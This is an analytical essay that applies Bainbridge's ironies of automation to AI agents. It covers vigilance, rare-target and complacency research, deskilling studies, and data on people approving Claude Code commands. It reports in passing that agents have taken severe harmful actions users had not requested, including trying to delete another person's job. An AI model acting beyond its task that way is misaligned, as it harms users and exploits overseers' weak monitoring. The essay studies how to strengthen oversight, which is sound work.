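# Bainbridge's ironies of automation and what AI usage logs can show about human oversight

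## Bainbridge's argument and the question about AI usage

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in the paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with human operators that engineers hope to remove. Automation here means having a machine do what a person used to do. The people who remain get the jobs that people do worst, watching for rare faults and stepping in when one occurs, and they lose the daily practice that would have prepared them. Researchers have since extended the argument from power stations and aircraft to AI systems that write code and complete long tasks on their own.

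AI companies now publish figures on how much work their users delegate entirely and how much they do jointly with the AI. If Bainbridge was right about control rooms, a rise in delegation might be an early sign that people are losing the ability to supervise the systems they delegate to. Whether she was right and whether the figures support this interpretation are separate questions, and both need examining.

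### Operators and designers in 1983

Bainbridge's operators worked in the control rooms of process plants, such as power stations and steelworks, where they read instruments and adjusted controls to keep the process within its limits. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) draws on her first-hand study of operators who shared out electricity among five steel-melting furnaces. The electricity board allowed the works a fixed amount in each half hour. The works paid severe financial penalties if it went over that amount, and made less steel if it stayed well under. Each furnace went through a cycle of about five hours, usually at a different stage from its neighbours, and a second operator ran those stages. So the operator sharing out the power had to know what every furnace was doing, and what it would need next, to cut power where it would do least damage.

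She also took examples from the flight deck. A pilot supervising an autopilot is in much the same position, with the added difficulty of being unable to shut down the aircraft in flight.

Designers of the period wanted automatic devices and computers to replace human control, planning and problem solving. In practice they automated only parts of a plant's operation, so normal running and shutdown might be automatic while a person still handled start-up and abnormal conditions. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the support at the time for automating further. He writes that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which investigators blamed partly on operator error, managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators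 from such systems altogether.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer's view that the operator is unreliable and inefficient, and so should be eliminated. She pointed out that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating trouble. Designers also never eliminate the operator completely, because the operator still has to do whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The job becomes an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose to suit a human being, and designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

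Automation leaves the human operator two tasks, monitoring and takeover. The operator monitors the automatic system to check that it is working correctly, and when it is not, must resume control or work out what has gone wrong. In some plants, the operator monitoring the system only has to call a more experienced colleague. Bainbridge thought this simply moved the problem to the colleague, who will be no better prepared if he or she has not practised either.

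An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skill, long-term knowledge of the plant, and up-to-date knowledge of its current state. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Diagnosing a fault requires an understanding of how the plant behaves, which people develop through practice and feedback and don't retain from classroom teaching alone. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now and what it is about to do. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out.

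Automation takes away the practice and involvement that keep operators skilled. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. When they take over, they may make the process oscillate, and then they cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. A takeover also usually means that something is already wrong and needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

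Bainbridge argued that monitoring is harder than it looks. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive monitor cannot check a computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because a computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The monitor can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how far the monitor's judgement can be trusted.

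Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". The central irony is that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone in continuous control of the process could do.

Bainbridge suggests that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that no one has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies more than set responses. Operators of a plant that almost never needs them also get none of the experience that frequent alarms would give them in ordinary work. Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, where the need for trained operators is least visible, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

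Bainbridge's argument implies that automation weakens human oversight in three ways. People monitor poorly when a system rarely fails. They lose skills when the machine does the work for them, and their successors may never learn those skills. They also don't know the current state of the work when they have to take over, because they haven't been doing it.

Bainbridge did not claim that this happens equally everywhere. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, she recommended that the machine stop itself, so that nobody needs to take over. Where failures unfold within seconds, even a well-trained person could not respond in time, and she thought that engineers should either provide a reliable automatic response or, if the consequences of failure are unacceptable, not build the plant. Her argument applies most to failures that are slow enough for a person to make a difference, in processes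 that are too costly to simply stop. Her paper contains no new data. It draws on other people's studies and her own observations, such as a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She read this as a sign of how much skill matters to people whose job had become "very boring but very responsible".

### How the paper has fared

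Strauch reports that by November 2016 Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper, about three times as many as cited a well-known 1980 article in which Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry raised similar worries about cockpits. In a more interesting test, he examined whether later accidents resembled the ones she had described.

One of them involved a cruise ship with 4,454 people on board. The captain and his deputy, the staff captain, engaged an automatic navigation system set for the wrong sea state, and the ship began to wander. They widened the steering limits to silence the resulting alarms, which made the wandering worse, then left the bridge and handed the watch to the second mate, who did not know the settings. When the turns grew, he took manual control, as operators learn to do, but his corrections produced growing swings until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring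 298 people. The swings closely match Bainbridge's description. However, investigators partly blamed the captains' settings and inadequate training, so the case is better evidence about taking over without current knowledge than about skills fading through disuse.

Another case fits Bainbridge's remark that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. A Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with steadily increasing corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft fell into a spiralling dive from which the pilots only just recovered.

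Strauch was most troubled that pilots kept making the same error. Airliners crashed or overran the runway while landing at New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, and each time the pilots had relied on an automatic throttle to control their airspeed and failed to monitor it. Investigators study aviation accidents thoroughly and circulate their findings worldwide, which ought to make such repetition rare. In San Francisco, the throttle had switched, without malfunctioning, to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and the crew did not know. Their airline told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying, the opposite of what Bainbridge had advised.

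Strauch concluded that the ironies remain unresolved and will probably stay so. No developer can promise a system free of anomalies, so regulators and the public will keep wanting a person in charge, and that person will still face the difficulties Bainbridge described. The accidents are limited evidence for her theory because Strauch chose them because they fit it, and there is no matching count of the times a supervising crew caught a fault in time. However, he also reported that US air travel had become safer. When Bainbridge wrote, the United States had two or three major air transport accidents in a typical year; by 2017, its last fatal commercial jet accident was four years in the past. Strauch credited better hardware and software, procedures, safety oversight and training. Flight-deck automation also grew enormously over those decades. A system can evidently become safer overall while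 its operators become worse at rescuing it, so evidence that operators have become worse at this does not by itself show that harm has increased.

Safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker make a different complaint in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They argue that human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines and to which Bainbridge's paper belongs, has inherited from engineering a picture of the person as a faulty component. In this picture, variation in how people perform is a liability, and training, procedures, design and automation are ways of suppressing it. Hollnagel and Dekker hold that variation is an asset, because no designer foresees all the conditions of real work and people have to adapt to the rest. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure the display of their new patient-monitoring equipment before every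 operation. The staff came to call the reconfigured display the "normal" screen, although the equipment never started up that way.

Hollnagel and Dekker reason from cases and offer no measurements. I do not think—

on the strength of her own text—that the complaint damages Bainbridge much. The designer's low opinion of the operator is the premise she set out to criticise, and she ended by calling people impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. The objection does change what there is to lose. If people also keep systems running by improvising around conditions that no designer foresaw, a count of the faults they catch or miss will understate what goes when they withdraw from the work.

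### From control rooms to usage logs

Here, human oversight means a person's ability to notice that an automated system is going wrong, understand why, and stop or correct it. Many writers on AI instead use the phrase for the arrangements that let people oversee a system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override a system. The difference matters because a company can have all these mechanisms, including an approval button, while the people pressing the button have lost the ability to judge what they approve. Monitoring is also only part of oversight. For AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little or no input in between, *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time,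 and steering it.

Usage logs are the records an AI company keeps of what people do with its product. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, classifies samples of these records and publishes the results as its Economic Index. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated use when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no input of their own, such as "translate this document". Anthropic's January description of augmented use covers conversations in which the user learns something, works on a task through repeated exchanges, or gets feedback. The automated share is the percentage of conversations counted as automated use. Anthropic reported that automated use had overtaken augmented use on Claude's chat service but fell behind again by November 2025.

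The inference from these logs to human oversight runs as follows:

1. The automated share rises, which means that people are handing over more of their work.
2. People who hand over more work get less practice at it and pay less attention to how it is going.
3. With less practice and attention, they become worse at noticing failures, understanding them and correcting them.
4. The share rises before any serious failure exposes the weakness, so the logs give early warning.

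Bainbridge's mechanisms all explain how less practice and attention weaken oversight. Without practice, people lose the skill to understand and correct a failure. When they pay less attention, they are less able to notice a failure, and they also know less about the system's current state, which makes it harder to act once they have noticed a problem. Her paper gives no reason to think that a label on a conversation measures how much practice someone has given up, or that the label would change early enough to be useful, so those claims need separate evidence.

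Mitchell and colleagues make nearly the same inference. They apply Bainbridge's ideas to AI agents and argue that extended use wears down the abilities that oversight requires, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws together studies of critical thinking, overreliance and skill loss. They also point out that, unlike in the control rooms Bainbridge described, the user of an AI agent is often also its overseer, so the person who wants the task finished is also supposed to be checking it.

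Anthropic linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to a survey and found that those with a higher share of automated use were about as likely as others to report learning more with AI. Anyone who expects delegation to erode skill through lack of practice should have predicted a difference. But people are poor judges of skills they have stopped using, and Anthropic itself says the data do not rule out erosion.

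The evidence on attention is more direct, but it comes from one very unusual workplace. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the agents' pipelines. Heavy delegation there has therefore made attention scarce and created new monitoring work, so a good deal depends on how well people monitor.

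## Why people monitor reliable automation badly

Suppose an automated system makes one bad decision in every thousand. Someone who inspects all thousand finds nothing to correct 999 times, and every inspection takes attention away from other work. Most people respond by inspecting fewer decisions. The bad one then probably goes through unchecked, and unless it does visible damage, nobody learns that it was bad, so the system's record looks better than it is. The detection rate, the fraction of a system's actual failures that its overseer catches, can therefore fall a long way without anyone deciding to stop overseeing.

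People are partly right to check reliable systems less. Write p for the probability that a decision is faulty, d for the chance that an inspection would reveal the fault, L for the loss that catching it would prevent, and c for the effort of inspecting. An inspection is worthwhile only if p × d × L is greater than c, and p shrinks as a system becomes more reliable. If one decision in a thousand is faulty, and an inspection takes a minute and always reveals a fault, inspecting is worthwhile only when a fault would take more than a thousand minutes, or about 17 hours, to put right. Complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant because it has been reliable. To judge whether a low rate of checking is complacent, one also needs to know how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does.

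Overseers also miss failures for reasons that have little to do with trusting a machine. People get worse at monitoring the longer they do it, and they miss rare events more often than common ones, even at the start. Accidents usually involve a mix of these causes, but experiments can separate them, which is useful because the remedies differ. For example, a rest may help a tired overseer, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to doubt a system that has always worked.

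### Time on watch

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem because radar operators in the Second World War were missing targets after a fairly short time at their screens. He replaced the radar screen with a clock face on which a pointer moved in regular steps. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one about 12 times each half hour, and the watcher pressed a button on seeing a double jump. A session usually lasted two hours, and the watcher had nothing else to do.

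Mackworth found that after the first half hour, people missed more of the double jumps for the rest of the watch. Psychologists call this decline in performance the vigilance decrement. The double jumps came no less often later in the watch, so their rarity cannot explain the decline. A break after the first half hour fully restored performance. Shorter watches and feedback also helped, and amphetamines helped for a while. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is based on this research.

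Psychologists still disagree about why people monitor reliable automation badly. Some think monotony makes the mind disengage, while others think continuous attention is hard work that uses up a limited resource. Giving a bored monitor something extra to do should help if the first account is right and make things worse if the second is.

The clock test is also very different from most supervision of AI. Recognising a double jump takes no thought, whereas someone supervising a coding agent reads text, types instructions and takes breaks. We therefore shouldn't assume that the half-hour figure applies to supervising AI.

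### Rarity

Researchers who study visual search keep the task the same and vary how often a target appears. They call it "low prevalence" when targets are rare. In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the proportion of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%. The proportion of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

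The effect can be much larger when the targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliarity, since players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

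The evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because they become less willing to report them, rather than less able to see them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used a standard method that separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. When targets became rare, the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while sensitivity did not change reliably. Observers who are allowed to take back their last answer can catch their own mistakes, so at least some misses are hasty responses by people who could have seen the target.

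Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, but they did find a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. Users of AI agents get rather similar feedback when they approve a harmless command and watch the work continue, but unlike the experimental subjects, they aren't told when they miss something.

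The 1.8 figure is probably too high. Smaller studies in the collection reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data. But even a criterion shift half as large would be a serious problem for anyone whose job is to catch very rare faults.

### Learned trust

Unlike the people described above, the 40 participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had a machine doing the job for them. They used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions and corrected those it found. The participants had to catch the ones it missed.

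*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report from the year before, describes the design as used with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the computer caught one, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted off centre and press the right key. For some participants the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, and for others it caught 9. For the rest it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

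At first, both groups caught the computer's misses at similar rates. From the second block onwards, people with the changeable computer caught significantly more, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80%. People with the constant computer stayed at a low rate. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a complete failure. The constant group improved but never did as well as the other group, even though both had monitored equally well by hand before the experiment.

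Averaged over the blocks, the two groups' computers failed equally often, so the difference came from whether the failure rate stayed constant. Seven failures in ten minutes is hardly rare, yet within the constant group, people whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two. With so few people in each condition, though, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Parasuraman's team had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter hardens that view.

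The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable, but also that they should focus on the two manual tasks. The low detection rates are therefore slightly weaker evidence of poor monitoring, since they partly reflect people following instructions. The instructions don't explain the gap between the groups, because both received the same ones.

The most informative result about the mechanism came when Parasuraman and colleagues took the other tasks away. With only the gauges to watch, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. So participants could see the failures, but missed them when something else needed their attention and the computer had given them no reason to keep looking. Mackworth's watchers, by contrast, got worse even though they had nothing else to do.

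The diverted attention also does some good. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks at a time and found that people performed better at some of the tasks they still did by hand. Asked afterwards what had gone wrong in the automated task, people reported between a quarter and a half of its small deviations, depending on the task. These fractions are rough because only six people supervised each task and they answered from memory. The benefit of automation and the weak monitoring seem to come from the same shift of attention, so it is hard to get the benefit without also weakening the monitoring.

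Experience does not solve the problem. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. This fits the visual search results for professionals. Better-designed training could still help, particularly if the machine's reliability varies during the training, but more hours with a dependable system are likely to teach people to rely on it.

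People sometimes rely less on automation when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes an older observation that operators let a computer make most of the assignment decisions when little was happening, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. The observation concerns who makes decisions, which is different from noticing faults, but it is still a reason not to assume that busy people always trust the machine.

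### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file, which gives them a chance to catch bad actions. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of these permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

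A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how well people monitor. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them, and Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. It is more accurate to say that these users have stopped monitoring individual commands than that they have become bad at it.

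Measuring how well people monitor requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were in a coding study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

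Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. Chance alone could move that rate by only about two percentage points either way. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% may be a vigilance decrement, but learned trust would produce the same decline. Someone who has answered 50 prompts has had more time to tire and has also seen 50 harmless commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing of the swap at random.

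Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start, before a long session could have worn them down, so most of the failure needs another explanation. Perhaps they had learned from other software to click "approve" to get on with the job, or perhaps some of them read the command and did not realise that it was dangerous. Parasuraman's study included a condition in which participants only watched the gauges, but this study had no comparable group that only judged commands, with no coding to finish. We therefore cannot tell how many misses were due to inattention and how many to lack of knowledge. Testers would not have lost knowledge over 50 prompts, though, so if the decline in their detection rate is real, inattention must account for some of the misses.

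Anthropic also gives no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands. Without it, we can't know whether they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or could tell them apart but had grown unwilling to object. The visual search research suggests the second, but it concerns spotting letters, weapons and tumours, which is a different skill from reading a shell command.

Two further limits affect how far the 13.6% applies elsewhere. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where no one's real files were at risk, so they had much less reason to read what was on the screen than a developer with a live customer database. Anthropic also published the result in support of replacing most prompts with an automated check, and a poor human score helped the case for that change. That doesn't make the number wrong, but an independent group might well have added the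 missing conditions.

There is a little evidence from real work. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical, so this figure can't be used to calculate a detection rate. It does show that serious actions get past people approving commands in their own projects. The testers' 13.6% suggests that routine approval can be very weak protection, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often developers in general would catch a dangerous command.

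### Judging decisions one cannot check

Bainbridge thought that missed failures were more than a problem of attention. In her view, even a perfectly attentive monitor had "an impossible task", because a person could not check the decisions of a faster and more exact computer in real time and was poorly placed to judge whether they were acceptable.

Bainbridge argues that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement begins. Checking also takes effort. She cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

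The argument needs some adjustment for AI agents. Bainbridge was writing about decisions that engineers could fully specify, so there was at least a correct answer to compare the computer's decision with. When a user asks an agent to tidy up a project, no complete specification exists. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. To an approver, the command would look like exactly what the user had asked for. To spot the error, the approver would have to know whose job it was, which the text of the command does not show.

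A coding agent that has asked for permission, however, does nothing until it gets an answer, while a steel furnace or an aircraft carries on as its operator thinks. Bainbridge thought people were good problem solvers when they had time, and here the user can take as long as they like. The pressure comes from the user's own wish to get the job done and from the amount there is to check. The reading load that Wilmers and colleagues described at Anthropic is a milder form of the same impossibility, because a person could check any one item but could not check them all and still do much else.

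### Bainbridge's remedies

People cannot watch reliably for unlikely events, so Bainbridge wanted an automatic alarm to do it. She recognized that somebody would then have to notice when the alarm itself stopped working. She also warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators more than it helped them.

A permission prompt is a poor alarm by these standards, because it appears for whole classes of action whether or not anything is wrong. If an automated check lets safe actions through and prompts the user only when it detects something suspicious, the user sees far fewer prompts and has far more reason to read each one, because a larger share deserve a refusal. Anthropic's replacement for routine prompts works roughly this way, and returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Bainbridge's question about the alarm remains unanswered, since no human sees an action that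 the check wrongly passes. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Bainbridge also held that automatic systems should fail obviously. A gradual decline in performance, which engineers often admire as graceful degradation, gives a monitor nothing to notice. The failures of Parasuraman's simulated computer were about as far from obvious as possible, because its green light stayed on. An AI agent's failures are often hard to notice too, because it writes harmful commands in the same format as harmless ones. Prompts that now show only the command could state its likely effect ("this deletes 2,000 files and cannot be undone"). This would be more helpful to users who read the prompt but don't understand the command than to those who have stopped reading.

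Bainbridge also advised against proposals to keep monitors alert by artificially making failures more common, because operators would then stop trusting the system. Recent experiments suggest a way around this objection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. In some blocks, they mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and showed the student where it was after each one. The students then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Airport screening systems already do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifying screeners immediately after a detection that the weapon was a test.

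The inserted targets need not damage trust, because nobody makes the machine itself fail and the person soon learns which cases were tests. A known error inserted in this way, called a seeded fault, can also be used to measure detection. But the improvement in detection may not extend to other kinds of error. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two different letters, how much the inserted displays helped people find a letter depended on how often those displays had contained it. Eye tracking suggested that the tests steered attention towards things that looked like the test targets, without making people inspect more of the display. By analogy, planting dangerous deletions among an agent's commands might make users better at catching deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password. Bainbridge's unknown faults, which nobody thought to simulate, would remain about as hard to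 catch as before.

Other ways of making people look harder have had discouraging results. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to remove the rarity effect, including showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at and making them wait before answering. A delay on the "approve" button would probably do no better. Adding a second searcher gave mixed results. The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But people then pick an item from every display, and when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was actually a target, the effect returned.

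Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, against 3% of its requests to take a single action. The account of rarity and reward would predict this difference, because plans are often worth changing and so worth reading. Users also see a plan before the work begins, when it is easy to change course, and the plan describes the task at the general level where Bainbridge thought a monitor could still judge it. Anthropic's figures cannot show which of these factors matters most, or whether people are good at reviewing plans. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or would prefer another approach, and the study did not test whether they would notice a dangerous step planted in one.

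Still, the contrast suggests that people who delegate to an agent continue to monitor it where they expect this to make a difference. That favours asking for human judgement at a few points where the answer is in doubt, and using alarms to monitor individual commands. This division can miss errors, because a plan to "remove the old test data" can be sensible while the command that carries it out names the wrong directory. A person reviewing the plan would find nothing wrong, and if no alarm goes off, nobody reads the command.

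## How skills fade or fail to form

A user who stops to read an agent's command must know enough to see what is wrong with it. People can lack that knowledge for two reasons. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as may happen to an engineer who wrote database code for ten years and then handed the job to an agent. Failure to acquire skill means never developing it because the machine did the work that would have taught it, as with a graduate who has only ever asked an agent for database code.

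Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same engineer before and after a period of automation. That test would show no change in a graduate who never learned the skill, so they have to compare the graduate with someone who learned without automation. Employers can also overlook the graduate's problem because nobody's work gets worse.

Bainbridge also separated hands-on skill from the knowledge an operator needs to diagnose a fault. Hands-on skill is the ability to control a process smoothly, and she thought disuse particularly weakens its finer points, such as how large a correction to make and when. Diagnosis depends on long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which lets an operator think of something new to try in a situation nobody planned for.

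Bainbridge gave two reasons why someone who only monitors a machine will be short of this knowledge. First, how easily people recall something depends on how often they use it, so veterans forget what they no longer practise. She asks the reader to think of a subject they passed an exam in at school and have ignored since. Second, people develop this knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Classroom teaching is no substitute, so newcomers who only monitor the machine may never learn it.

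A coding agent can take away both the use of a skill and the feedback on it. If the agent writes a function, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes, the user sees only working code and misses the errors from which they would have learned how the program behaves.

### Pilots flying without automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether hands-on skills or thinking skills fade more. They gave 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about five hours of tests that included flights in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots used different amounts of automation to fly arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. To test thinking skills, the researchers had the pilots navigate by radio beacons instead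 of the flight management computer, which normally follows the whole route. They also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made the altimeter, heading indicator and airspeed readings go wrong one at a time.

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with the autopilot off and no flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. In the simulator, the pilots did rather well without either aid. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. They did worst when the flying was partly automated. In missed approaches, they strayed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand and an automatic throttle managed the speed, compared with 2 of 32 when they controlled everything themselves.

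The pilots did much worse at navigation, and only one completed it without a significant error. They still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 tuned the radio correctly and 15 reached the beacon, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards.

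When the instruments failed, the pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases. But five of them never checked the faulty altimeter against the working ones, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. With false airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots in a simulator expect trouble, so their success at noticing the failures is weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary flights. They lacked the skills for the next part of human oversight, which is working out what has failed and correcting it.

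Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, which is a serious gap in the study. Navigating by beacon and resolving false airspeed readings may be harder than holding a speed, and pilots may always have been worse at them. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that helps because it tested the same people before and after a break from flying. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, calculating and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

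About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer running and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the computer does, and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots it is equally possible that some are less attentive in general, and so both daydream and navigate badly.

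Bainbridge worried about the loss of both diagnostic and manual control skills, and this evidence supports her more on diagnosis. That is bad news for supervisors of AI agents, because their work involves hardly any hand-eye skill and depends almost entirely on the kind of skill that pilots seem to forget.

### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used past records from four Polish centres to compare unaided colonoscopies from before and after the centres introduced AI, to see how doctors who regularly used it performed without it.

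Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before, and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, which remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers told The Hospitalist that every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

All the centres adopted the AI, so the effects of any other change there at the same time would look like effects of the AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

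The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher rates. Part of that pattern is probably luck, because a centre with an unusually good early period will tend to return towards its normal level. But this kind of luck doesn't easily explain why the combined rate fell, and the researchers say that rates fell at several centres and for most of the doctors.

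Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because these doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies. They may have lost some ability to spot adenomas, or they may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark them, much as the people in Parasuraman's experiment stopped looking at gauges that a computer was monitoring. A habit of waiting should fade after a few weeks of unaided work, bringing the detection rate back up, but a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. A hospital would need to know which had happened before choosing a remedy.

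### Learning with an AI

The evidence on skills failing to form is stronger, because researchers can give an AI to some learners at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had used the programming language Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

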